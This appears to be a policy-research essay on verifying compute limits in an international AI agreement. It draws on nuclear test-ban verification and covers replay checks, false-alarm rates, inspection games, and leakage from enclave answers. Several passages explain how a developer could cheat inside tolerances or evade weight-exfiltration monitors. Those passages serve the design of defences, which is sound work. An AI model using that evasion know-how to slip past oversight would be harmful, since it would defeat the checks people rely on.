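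Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined the question in its 1988 study *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. Citing that study, van der Vink and Paine report that even with the best correction, the estimated yields of a few Soviet tests were above the 150-kiloton limit. All of these estimates were within the scatter expected if every true yield had been legal.

Officials put the method's uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. To hold false alarms to 5 per cent, the alarm threshold would have had to be about 268 kilotons. With a factor of 1.3, which seismologists thought they could reach with calibration and stations inside the Soviet Union, the threshold could have been about 187. Neither government adopted such a threshold, so each new reading above 150 could restart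 the dispute.

Some officials treated uncertainty as evidence of violations. In June 1988 the director of the American arms control agency told Congress that the administration called violations likely because it could not yet meet its aim of verifying compliance beyond reasonable doubt. By that reasoning, a less accurate instrument would strengthen the case against the accused.

The Reagan administration distrusted seismographs and preferred a method called CORRTEX. A cable runs down a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the rate at which the shock wave crushes it indicates the yield. In August and September 1988 each country watched a test at the other's site in a Joint Verification Experiment. CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet seismographs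 had shown 140 kilotons, which was within the legal limit. For the Soviet explosion, *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated 118 kilotons from seismographs within 750 kilometres.

A reading of 163 is not alarming when the method has an uncertainty of 30 per cent, because anyone who tests close to a cap will sometimes get a reading above it. Two years later the Bush administration softened the old charge, saying that "past evidence suggested" breaches. The two sides agreed on new verification rules, including on-site measurement of the larger tests, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

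Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban deliberately prolonged the dispute. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site, so neither man was neutral. But the half-sized correction and the late calibration did damage regardless of anyone's motives.

The parties to an AI agreement could calibrate far more easily. Each could run a few harmless training jobs of known size on the other's hardware and see what the program reported. They should do this before ratification, because an error margin is of little use if the program overstates the size of jobs by 20 per cent on one side's chips.

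### Cheating inside the margin

A tolerance is also an invitation. If the alarm sounds at 1.049 × 10^26, why not train to 1.048?

In nuclear testing, noise discouraged countries from exploiting the margin for error. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 200-kiloton test might look like 150 but might equally look like 250 or more, and the testing country could not see the other side's seismographs first. An AI developer can run the approved program on its own records in advance and stop just below the alarm threshold, so a published margin of 4.9 per cent in effect raises the cap by 4.9 per cent. If the parties want nobody to exceed 10^26, they can set the alarm threshold there and the nominal cap at 9.5 × 10^25.

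The two sides could also make the alarm level unpredictable by drawing it at random, anywhere from zero to 10 per cent above the cap, after the prover has committed to its records. If each side committed to a secret number beforehand and they combined the two, neither would control the draw. A run measured at 4.9 per cent over the cap would then fail about half the time. This would cause more false alarms near the cap. With a 3 per cent error, an honest run of exactly 10^26 would fail 12 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. A prover that planned its runs 5 per cent below the cap would fail about 0.6 per cent of the time, which seems a fair reward for caution. The IAEA gets a similar effect by randomising the dates of some inspections and giving little notice.

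A cheat might spread the excess over many runs. Suppose it trains 20 models, each 2 per cent over the cap, and cannot predict the readings. Each run has a 16 per cent chance of tripping the 4.9 per cent alarm, so at least one almost certainly will. But an honest prover with 20 runs exactly at the cap also has a 64 per cent chance of at least one alarm, so individual alarms hardly distinguish the two.

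Averaging the readings works much better because random errors partly cancel. The error of an average over 20 runs is only 0.67 per cent. An alarm set 1.1 per cent above the cap would keep the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate and catch the patient cheat 91 per cent of the time. The IAEA keeps a running total of unaccounted-for material for the same purpose. The enclave could calculate the average itself and release only another pass or fail verdict.

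The serious weakness of a running total is systematic error, which pushes every reading the same way. According to the IAEA's glossary, repeating a measurement does not reduce this kind of error. If the program reads 2 per cent high, an honest prover at the cap will look exactly like the patient cheat and will fail the cumulative test 91 per cent of the time. The American seismologists made this kind of mistake, and more Soviet tests would not have corrected it. Cumulative limits therefore need calibration even more than single checks do.

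The allowance for unexplained fails is easier to abuse than the margin. A state entitled to seven unexplained fails a year might use one to cover a serious violation. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations could produce the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent, and it would count as a single fail.

The word "slight" was meant to deal with this in the nuclear case. An AI agreement should replace it with a number, for instance by limiting the allowance to readings less than 10 per cent over the cap. An enclave that reports only pass or fail cannot distinguish such a reading from one of 3 × 10^26, so the program would need a second, higher alarm, which would disclose a little more. A fail within the allowance should also remain unexplained rather than forgiven, so that if a defector later produces the missing logs, the prover cannot excuse the fail as one of its seven allowed fails.

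### Making cheating a bad bet

A tolerance is too generous if a party can expect to gain by cheating. Under the rule that Cankaya takes from Aumann and Lindell, the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain to deter cheating. If the probability of detection is 20 per cent, the IAEA's lowest common level, the penalty must be more than five times the gain, while at 90 per cent a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough.

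The rule assumes that a cheater keeps what it gained. If a cheater who is caught must also delete the illegal model, a lower probability of detection is enough to deter cheating. With a gain of 5 and a penalty of 10, the required probability falls from a half to a third.

False alarms weaken deterrence as well as causing quarrels. If honest provers are sometimes penalised too, obeying the rule no longer guarantees that they avoid the penalty. The deterrent is therefore the penalty multiplied by the difference between the detection probability and the false-alarm rate. For a run 10 per cent over the cap and a penalty of 10, the three settings in the table of alarms give deterrents of 9.0, 8.3 and 6.0. All of them exceed a gain of 5, so the parties could choose the strictest false-alarm rate, one in a thousand, and still deter this cheat. They should probably lean towards that rate, because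 other governments will support a penalty if most of the fail verdicts behind it are correct.

The remaining difficulty is that the verifier can adapt too. If it expects compliance, it sees little reason for expensive investigations and cuts back on them, which makes cheating worthwhile again. Mathematicians study this interaction as an inspection game, an approach that Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and others have applied to nuclear safeguards.

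Suppose the prover gains 5 by cheating if the verifier doesn't investigate and loses 10 if it does. The verifier loses 1 by investigating and 20 if a violation goes undiscovered. If both choose freely, neither can settle on a fixed habit without the other exploiting it. The stable outcome is for the verifier to investigate a third of the time and the prover to cheat 5 per cent of the time, because neither can then do better by changing its own behaviour.

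Doubling the penalty to 20 does not reduce cheating. The verifier investigates only a fifth of the time, since that is now enough to keep the prover from gaining by cheating, and the prover still cheats 5 per cent of the time. If the verifier instead commits in advance to investigating slightly more than a third of the time, whatever it expects to find, the prover can expect to lose by cheating and will stop if it weighs its interests. This works only if the prover believes that the verifier will keep investigating through years of clean results, which is a strong reason to write the rate of checks into the agreement along with the tolerance.

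The numbers are harder to estimate for real governments than for invented ones. A state that expected one forbidden training run to give it a lasting military advantage might decide that the advantage outweighed any penalty its rivals could impose. No tolerance would then be strict enough to deter it, and the agreement would have to rely on stopping the run before it finished.

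## How often an honest AI developer would fail the check

Whether a fail should carry serious consequences depends largely on how often honest developers get one. If they rarely fail and can usually show why when they do, an unexplained fail is strong evidence of cheating. If they fail often, the parties need a tolerance and a well-tested program before they penalize a fail.

An honest developer can fail the check because the replay doesn't reproduce the recorded result or because the program misclassifies the job's purpose. Researchers have measured replay errors fairly well for models in everyday use, but much less well for training. There is almost no evidence on how often programs misclassify a job's purpose.

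### Why an honest replay can differ

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, the sum rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does billions of additions for every word it generates, many of them in parallel.

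A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from one starting value, called a seed, so a replay with the same seed adds the same numbers. It will then pick the same token unless the top two totals are so close that a rounding difference swaps them. After a swap, the replayed text would normally diverge from the recorded text. Verifiers avoid this by giving the model the recorded text before each token and checking whether the replay picks the same token.

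*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) investigated the causes of these differences on NVIDIA chips running standard software. A server usually processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software divides up the sums. The content of the other customers' requests made no difference in any test. Assigning different layers of the model to different chips also made no difference, but splitting the arithmetic within a layer can change the results. One software update left the results unchanged, while two older versions gave internal values that differed by 1 to 5 per cent. Different physical chips of the same model gave identical results.

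Under fixed conditions, Cankaya found true randomness only where the software used atomic operations, which let parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In the tests, these operations caused randomness only in some software for compressed models. The prover could have recorded the cause of every other difference.

### Accepting small differences

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that exact replay is rarely practical. It cites an experiment in which one large model gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 attempts, even with random sampling turned off. Its method therefore measures how far a replay differs from the record and compares that gap with the differences between honest set-ups.

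They tested three open models on 2,000 prompts. The honest set-ups used various chips and software. The faulty ones changed something that should have stayed fixed, for instance by running a compressed copy of the model. A verifier would care about that fault because compression frees computing power, which a prover could use for undeclared work. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, the share of tokens that matched the replay was:

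| Set-up | Honest or faulty | Tokens that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip and software as the replay | Honest | over 99% |
| Four chips sharing the work | Honest | 98% |
| Older type of chip | Honest | 97% |
| Different software | Honest | 95% |
| Slightly more random word choice | Faulty | 99% |
| Compressed working memory | Faulty | 96% |
| Model compressed to 4 bits per weight | Faulty | 93% |
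| Wrong seed | Faulty | 85% |

No single cut-off separates the honest rows from the faulty ones. Karvonen and colleagues get better results by measuring how far each recorded token scored below the replay's top token and averaging over many tokens. Even then, the honest set-up with different software had a larger average shortfall than the model compressed to 4 bits. They left that set-up out of their main results for this model, and say users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. The parties to an agreement would have to make the same decision. A list of approved software would help honest developers avoid switching to software that could make them appear to be cheating.

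With that set-up excluded and false alarms held to 1 per cent, the test separated the 4-bit model from the honest ones almost perfectly after 1,000 tokens, and did the same for compressed working memory after 10,000. It did not detect the slightly more random word choice even after 10,000 tokens, but it did after a few thousand when the replay used the same chips and software as the original.

The researchers chose the 1 per cent rate, so it doesn't measure how often an honest developer would fail in practice. Longer samples could lower the rate, provided the developer's equipment keeps behaving as it did when the verifier set the threshold.

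Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that offered the same open model to the public. Three differed from the reference by more than its ordinary numerical noise. For two of these, an old template for formatting the customer's prompt probably caused much of the difference. The results show how easily a replay can use different settings from the original job, but they don't give a failure rate for careful developers, because none of the companies was trying to satisfy an inspector.

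A bug in the developer's service can also cause a failed check. Karvonen and colleagues mention one at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens. Nobody was cheating, but a replay would have correctly failed those jobs because the service was not doing what its operator believed.

### When every long answer looks suspicious

The same kind of replay can help detect an intruder who hides a model's weights in its ordinary replies. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculate that their detector would limit the hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic from a 30-billion-parameter model, so a theft that might have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

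The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 1 per cent, but the body gives 0.01 per cent. If the rate applies to each token separately, a 1 per cent rate would flag about 99 per cent of honest 500-token replies, and a 0.01 per cent rate would flag about 5 per cent. The paper also reports that about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from one model received the worst possible suspicion score. If such tokens occurred independently of one another, about 39 per cent of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one.

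Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of honest tokens across four models did not match the replay, and 41 to 87 per cent of honest replies contained at least one mismatch. They also applied Rinberg and colleagues' criteria to sequences of 250 honest replies, with an alarm set to go off at the first token in the most serious category. It went off in at least 98 per cent of the sequences.

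Their alternative keeps a running score of the evidence across replies. The score starts at 1, rises when a reply contains a kind of mismatch that is rare in honest replies, and otherwise stays level or falls. The rises and falls are set so that an honest developer's score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 and sets off the alarm is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Adding another 1 in 200 for the chance that the starting rate was measured badly brings an honest developer's total risk of a false alarm to at most 1 per cent.

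In the experiment, none of the 1,000 honest sequences for each model failed the check, although all of them reshuffled the same 250 replies. The method caught every sequence from a crude attacker, typically within 15 replies. A better-informed attacker, who kept close to the pattern of honest mismatches, was much harder to catch. On two of the models, the method detected at most 1.7 per cent of this attacker's sequences, because those models produced more honest mismatches that the attacker could imitate.

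The guarantee also requires measuring the normal rate during a period of known honest operation, on the same equipment and with the same mix of requests. A company can arrange this on its own servers, but a verifier can't assume that a rival state is operating honestly. The state could run unusually noisy software during the measurement to get a looser alarm threshold. The two sides would do better to measure the normal rate together, on machines that both have inspected.

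### Demanding an exact match

Cankaya objects that any accepted difference gives a cheat both room to hide and an excuse. In Cankaya's experiments, a replay could match the original to the last bit if the prover had recorded five things:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among the chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the size of the batch at each step

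The verifier does not need the same chips. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, a 2026 paper, cites a standard limit that results are exactly repeatable only if the two chips have the same architecture and number of processing units and use the same version of the software toolkit. Cankaya avoided this limit with a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. The program is slow, but random sampling keeps the work manageable. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical exchanges with a much larger model would occupy at least 30 server processors for a day.

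The imitation program covers only NVIDIA chips, and Cankaya built it for models that use all their weights for every token, but most leading models use only some of theirs. Cankaya argues that these models need no new kinds of arithmetic, and found that real chips usually repeated their results exactly when running them too.

The developer's main burdens are keeping the records and avoiding software that uses atomic operations. Some software gives the same result for any batch size, so the prover need not record the batch size. Cankaya cites one version that was about 20 per cent slower and another from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reports very little loss of speed. But a replay then can't show how many requests the chip was handling, and an undeclared request in the batch could be hidden work.

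Requiring an exact match does not prevent an honest developer from failing, but the usual cause becomes record-keeping errors instead of rounding. One wrong version number could make every replay from that server fail. Such a mistake should be easy to trace, because the enclave can try the likely alternatives. If the prover declared a batch of four, and only a batch of five reproduces every bit, the declaration was wrong. It would still be unclear whether the prover left out the fifth request through a clerical mistake or to hide that work.

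Another way to get exact results is to use integer arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences because whole-number addition gives the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (2026) reports that a language model run this way gave identical outputs on two quite different types of processor. However, the developer would have to run its models in this arithmetic from the start, and the paper compares the system's speed with its own slow baseline, not with a normal AI service.

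Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical comparison to remain necessary where providers use many kinds of chips and software. That is probably right for a customer testing a company that keeps no detailed records. But an arms control agreement can require those records in advance, so exact replay looks like the better basis for checking models in everyday use. Statistical comparison would still help after an exact replay fails, because a small difference would suggest a wrong setting and a large one would suggest a different model.

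### Training and silent hardware errors

The invented dispute is about a training run, and Cankaya did not test training. In training, the computer runs the model forwards and then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The backward calculation can use atomic operations, and so can the step in which chips combine their results. Software that performs the operations in a fixed order exists for both steps, and Cankaya cites DeepSeek's practice as evidence that leading developers already prefer it.

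A verifier would replay only parts of a long run. In the method *OVIG* (2026) describes, the developer commits to the state of the model at regular intervals. A checker then loads one saved state, repeats the declared steps and compares the result with the next saved state. Each segment starts from a saved state, so small differences cannot build up over the whole run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this kind of partial replay in a mutually trusted data centre as moderately feasible, within one to five years.

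Checks on training also differ in how exact a match they require. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) replays blocks of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, inside an enclave. The data must match their hashes exactly, but the calculated numbers need only agree within a tolerance. *SciCheck* (2026) instead uses statistics for the whole run. It rejects a run if too much of the record looks abnormal, or if the entries for too many steps are nearly identical to those from one pass through the data earlier, since a forger might copy old entries to fill a gap.

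Faulty chips make it harder to insist on exact results. Sometimes a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for this fault with training on healthy ones. Most of the errors were small, but they could still lead to a model with different final weights. Since the researchers chose machines already known to be faulty, their results can't show how common the problem is.

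Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, warn that silent errors can look like ordinary rounding noise. They watch for potentially harmful changes to the weights and repeat the latest training step when one appears, a method that worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. However, an error too small to harm the model could go undetected and still spoil an exact replay months later.

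How often an honest developer would fail depends on the rate of silent errors. The hypothetical run, with 10,000 chips working for 70 days, uses about 17 million chip-hours. Suppose that one silent error goes undetected per million chip-hours, and that the prover saved the model often enough to divide the run into 1,000 segments. About 17 segments would then fail an exact replay. A verifier who replayed 22 segments at random would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a prover who had falsified a tenth of the run, but an honest prover would fail the same check about 31 per cent of the time. A tolerance for small differences would clear most of those honest failures if the small errors that Ma and colleagues saw are typical.

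Developers may already have the data to replace that guess with a real figure. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites a study of silent errors covering 35 million chip-hours, about twice what the hypothetical run would use.

### Judging what a job was for

An exact replay can prove that a model wrote a particular text, but not that the rules allowed anyone to ask for it. Cankaya's examples of possible rules include bans on covert influence campaigns, on fraud, and on helping unapproved users with work that could lead to weapons of mass destruction. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme might ask the same question about a virus in the same words.

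Cankaya proposes having AI inspectors read such records, and notes that an honest developer could fail because the software misjudged a borderline case. The error rate of AI inspectors in this role is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Rowstron's AI auditor, which was less reliable on questions of judgement than on questions of fact.

Even a very accurate inspector could produce many false alarms. Cankaya expects automatic screening to cover millions of jobs a day. At one million a day, an inspector that wrongly failed one honest job in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms a day, or more than 3,600 a year.

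The remedies for numerical errors do little to fix the inspector's mistakes. An inspector that runs reproducibly will make the same mistake on a second run, or on each of three computers. If each side uses its own inspector, the inspectors will sometimes disagree about borderline cases, and each disagreement will end without a verdict. Letting the inspector return "unsure" would keep some doubtful cases from becoming accusations, but people would then have to settle them.

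Errors are also hard to define. Two governments may honestly disagree about whether a request was part of a weapons programme, whereas two replays either match or don't. The governments would first have to agree on the right answers to a large set of sample cases, then test the inspector on similar ones that it had not seen. This is another reason for the enclave to report a failed replay separately from a forbidden use, since a numerical mismatch is much better evidence that something in the record is wrong.

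### A trial of the whole system

The replay experiments each tested only one part of a check, and the researchers chose the jobs themselves. No one knows the error rate of the complete system, from the network tap to the final verdict, when capable people are trying to defeat it. If a check had five stages and each wrongly failed one honest job in 500, about 1 per cent of honest jobs would fail at least one stage.

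The advance testing that Cankaya asks for could be a trial lasting several months on a real cluster. One team would train models and serve customers as usual, following the rules as well as it could. The trial should include crashes, chip replacements and software updates, since records are most likely to go wrong then. A second team would secretly break the rules in some jobs, and a third would play a hostile verifier and try to provoke fails. The investigators should not know which jobs were honest. For each fail, they would record where the check broke down and whether clarification or extra sampling explained it.

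The number of checks needed depends on how low an error rate the parties want to demonstrate. If 3,000 honest checks produced no unexplained fails, the parties could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks. The checks would have to come from many different jobs, because 3,000 samples from one training run share the same software and settings, and so the same mistakes.

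The trial would be less informative about cheating. If the second team hid 100 violations and the system caught 90, the true detection rate against that team's methods would probably lie between 82 and 95 per cent. But a government is unlikely to show a rival its best methods of hiding violations in a joint exercise, so the detection rate against actual cheating could be lower.

For the first few months after the agreement takes effect, the parties could continue the measurements without penalizing unexplained fails. This would show how often the check fails on real work. It would also tempt a prover to spoil some of its own records to get a larger allowance, so the two sides should investigate early fails as thoroughly as later ones.

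## How much secret information each further answer gives away

After a failed verdict, an innocent prover has to answer questions to clear itself, and any answer that clears it also reveals something about the secret records. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. If the answers are short, the two sides can at least calculate the most a verifier could learn from them.

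### Counting the possible answers

Leaked information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely. An answer that must come from a list of *m* possibilities reveals at most log₂(*m*) bits on average, so doubling the list raises that limit by one bit.

| What the enclave releases | Possible answers | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
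| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Data missing, replay failed or rule broken | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| True, false, unsure or error | 4 | 2 bits |
| A total from 1.0 to 9.9 × 10^26, to two digits | 90 | 6.5 bits |
| Which of 3,000 checked records is suspect | 3,000 | 11.6 bits |
| One page of readable log, 3,000 characters | 2^24,000 | 24,000 bits |

A reply of "true" or "false" can't carry more than one bit, whatever program picks it, even if the verifier has corrupted that program. The prover only has to make sure that no other information gets out.

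A single answer can reveal much more than the average. If the verifier asks whether the run used exactly 10,112 chips and the answer is yes, it learns the exact number. But the answer would nearly always be no, which reveals almost nothing.

Choosing the set of possible answers well can prevent most of the leakage. In the invented case, a total rounded to two digits would help to distinguish a bug from a violation, but it would reveal up to 6.5 bits. The enclave could instead report whether the total was close to double the declared figure, close to the declared run plus last year's training, or neither. That answer reveals at most 1.6 bits and is nearly as useful, provided that someone has already thought of the right explanation.

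### What ten questions can find

Copying a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take 100 billion sessions at the 80 bits per session that Rowstron's limit allows, but many secrets are much smaller than a model.

Suppose a rival wants to know what share of a developer's computing power goes to the last stage of training. It asks whether the share is above 50 per cent, then above 25 or 75 depending on the reply, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to one part in 1,024, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. A single bit can reveal whether the developer uses a particular method, which might save the rival months of failed experiments. Cankaya warns that leaking even a handful of bits from the enclave could be consequential, and says there is practically no tolerance for it.

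The verifier learns this much by choosing each question after hearing the last answer. If it had to submit all ten thresholds in advance, they would divide the range into only 11 bands, each about nine points wide. Two rounds of five would give 36 bands. The parties can therefore reduce the risk considerably by making the verifier submit its questions in batches.

A fixed list is also easier to examine. The prover can run ten yes-or-no questions on its own records and see exactly what the answers would give away. If each question may depend on earlier answers, there are 1,023 different questions the verifier might ask. Fixing the list isn't a complete defence, because ten oddly worded questions about the digits of a number can extract as much as ten follow-ups. The prover also needs a right to refuse questions that are irrelevant to the dispute.

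If the prover refuses a question after working out the answer, the refusal is a clue to that answer. The two sides should therefore approve the permitted types of question before any dispute, when a refusal can't depend on what a particular record contains. They should also limit the number of questions, to restrict any leaks they failed to foresee.

### Faults and silences

An enclave that sometimes releases nothing has three possible outcomes: pass, fail and no output. Cankaya therefore wants an agreed budget for faults, in which each deliberate fault counts as one leaked bit.

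One bit per fault may be too low an estimate, because a computer that remembers earlier checks could choose which check to spoil. If it spoils at most one of 3,000 checks, there are 3,001 possible outcomes, which can encode almost 12 bits. The timing of a result can carry information in the same way.

The general remedy is to remove the choice. The parties can wipe the computers between checks and release the results together in random order, so that the verifier sees how many checks broke off but not which ones. Cankaya's design already lets the prover's equipment forward results in batches or at random times.

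The budget can't be zero, because honest computers break down too. If the three computers disagree by accident in one check in 1,000, a year of 3,000 checks will produce about three silences. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable. Retries need care because a computer that can spoil the same check ten times has ten chances to send a signal. It would be sensible to count every retry against the budget and to replace the computer that disagreed before trying again.

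### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Many disputes are about whether a long calculation was done correctly. Computer scientists have a method for settling them without disclosing most of the calculation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed it in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) for a customer who hires several computing services and can't repeat their work. The customer gets the right answer if even one of the services is honest. The method takes its name from the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

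Suppose two parties run the same program and get different results after about a million steps. They call in a referee, who can do very little computing:

1. Each party commits to the state of its calculation, meaning everything in memory, at every step. The two agree on the first state and disagree on the last.
2. The referee asks both for the hash of the state halfway through.
3. If the two hashes match, the parties diverged in the second half. If they differ, the parties diverged in the first half.
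4. The referee repeats the question on the disputed half. Because 2^20 is 1,048,576, twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one.
5. The parties now agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The referee carries out the step and sees who was wrong.

The twenty comparisons reveal at most 20 bits, which identify where the parties diverged. The hashes reveal nothing more if the states are large and unpredictable. A small value needs extra protection, because a verifier who suspects that a batch size is under 100 can hash every number up to 100 and look for a match. Both parties can prevent this by mixing the same secret random string into each value before they hash it.

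In an AI agreement, the method fits best when the computers inside the enclave produce different results. It also works when a replay does not match the record, as long as the prover committed to enough intermediate states during the original run.

It could even help with a bug that all three computers share. The computers would agree with one another, so the prover would have to supply the conflicting result. For the restart bug, it could run its corrected program alongside the approved one, with both keeping a running total. With a million log entries, twenty rounds would find the first entry at which the totals differ, which is the first copied entry after the crash on day 50. The referee would need to see little more than that entry and the earlier one it duplicates.

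### What narrowing costs in practice

The original method is hard to apply to AI training, because one state can fill many gigabytes and hashing it after every step would take too long. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method by having the two parties save their models only at intervals. If they disagree, they rerun the disputed interval, saving more often, until the referee knows the exact training step in dispute. They then compare hashes within that step to find the first operation on which they disagree, such as one multiplication of two tables of numbers.

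In Verde, the parties have fewer than 100 hashes to compare at each level, so they send them all at once instead of repeatedly halving the stretch. With 20 saved states per level, a million steps take five rounds rather than twenty. The parties must recalculate less than 6 per cent of the training, and a model with 8 billion parameters needs a few hundred gigabytes of storage. With 100 saved states, the recalculation falls below 1.1 per cent, but the storage grows to a few terabytes. The referee's final operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

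The larger overhead comes from making two machines agree to the last bit when both are run honestly. Arun and colleagues wrote software that always adds numbers in the same order. On a suitable chip, it made training a model with a billion parameters 67 per cent slower. On an older chip with less memory, the same training took almost five times as long. Two parties must also do the work instead of one, so the total computation is at least double that of running the program alone, though Arun and colleagues put it below ten times.

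The software ran on one chip at a time and used 32-bit numbers, whereas a large training run runs on thousands of chips and usually uses shorter numbers. Cankaya's method of recording how the original software divided up its sums would avoid some of the slowdown, but Cankaya tested it only on everyday use of a model.

The last step may also be secret. Arun and colleagues let the referee know the model's structure, starting weights and training data, which a prover would want to hide from a rival. The referee should therefore be a program inside the enclave. For arithmetic, the parties could also keep dividing the last operation into smaller ones. If the dispute came down to multiplying two 32-bit numbers, showing them would reveal 64 bits out of trillions. A line from a log is harder to divide, and it might name a dataset that the prover wants to keep secret.

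Narrowing can establish only whether someone followed the program. If the two sides disagree about whether last year's training counts under the treaty, the referee would find the exact line where their totals differ, but would still not know whether the training counts.

### A warhead test that can show too much

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Alex Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and the computer scientist Boaz Barak applied this idea to inspecting nuclear warheads. The inspector wants to know whether an object matches a reference warhead, and the host wants to hide what both look like inside.

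*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing that number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob opens nine pairs of his choice and checks that they match. If Alice had rigged one pair, he would miss it one time in ten. She then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the two totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

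The real test uses neutrons instead of marbles. The host secretly loads two detector arrays with the same random counts, then a beam passes through each object and adds counts to the array behind it. Each array still looks random afterwards, so inspectors can study it freely. Only the difference between the two arrays is meaningful. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) described a version in which the inspector randomly assigns the loaded arrays to the objects. One round gives 50 per cent confidence, and five give 95 per cent.

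*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the full account in *Nature*, reports that the test can detect missing material "while revealing zero information". This holds when the objects match. But if Alice's bags contain 100 and 92 marbles, Bob's buckets will differ by eight, and he learns exactly how many are missing. In computer simulations by Glaser and colleagues, a matching object produced only statistical noise. Removing 800 grams of plutonium produced a pattern, and replacing the plutonium with lead produced a different one.

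A failed test can expose an honest host's secrets. Suppose the host presents a warhead that technicians repaired years ago with a slightly different part. The test would show the inspectors where the warhead differs from the reference and perhaps how, which could reveal a weakness in the design. An honest host with a defective item therefore reveals more than one with a perfect item, and it may refuse the test to protect its secrets rather than to hide cheating.

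The host could compare the objects privately first, but that doesn't help if the inspectors choose the object. The agreement could let the host withdraw a small number of objects without explanation, but the host might then withdraw the ones it has tampered with. A sealed instrument could instead make the comparison and show only a red or green light, but inspectors would lose the ability to see all the data, which is the method's main attraction.

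For AI, the parties should decide before any mismatch occurs what information the enclave will release about it. If the enclave released the numbers that differ between a replay and the record, a developer with a faulty chip would reveal values from inside its model. An answer of "small difference" or "large difference" reveals one bit, and is often enough to tell a wrong setting from a different model.

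### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI

Failure reveals less with a digital proof, because a prover whose statement is false can't produce one, so the verifier sees no pattern of differences. After a fail, an innocent prover might prove that, with one setting corrected, its committed records give a total below the cap. The verifier would learn only that this was true. Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback that could eventually replace the enclave.

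In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. That overhead has since fallen a long way for models in everyday use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for producing such proofs, and suggests that they could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. The code is open source (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*), so both sides of an agreement could examine it.

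Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. A single chip handles about 111 tokens per second. By default, each proof covers only the last token of a 1,024-token passage. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that this takes 71 to 93 times as much computation as having the model read the same text normally. Solberg's own system proves a whole reply from a model with 32 billion parameters, using 41 to 50 times the computation needed to produce the reply.

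Random sampling keeps the computing burden manageable. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model of 13 billion parameters, using older and slower proof methods. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent sure that less than 0.03 per cent of the day's work broke the rules.

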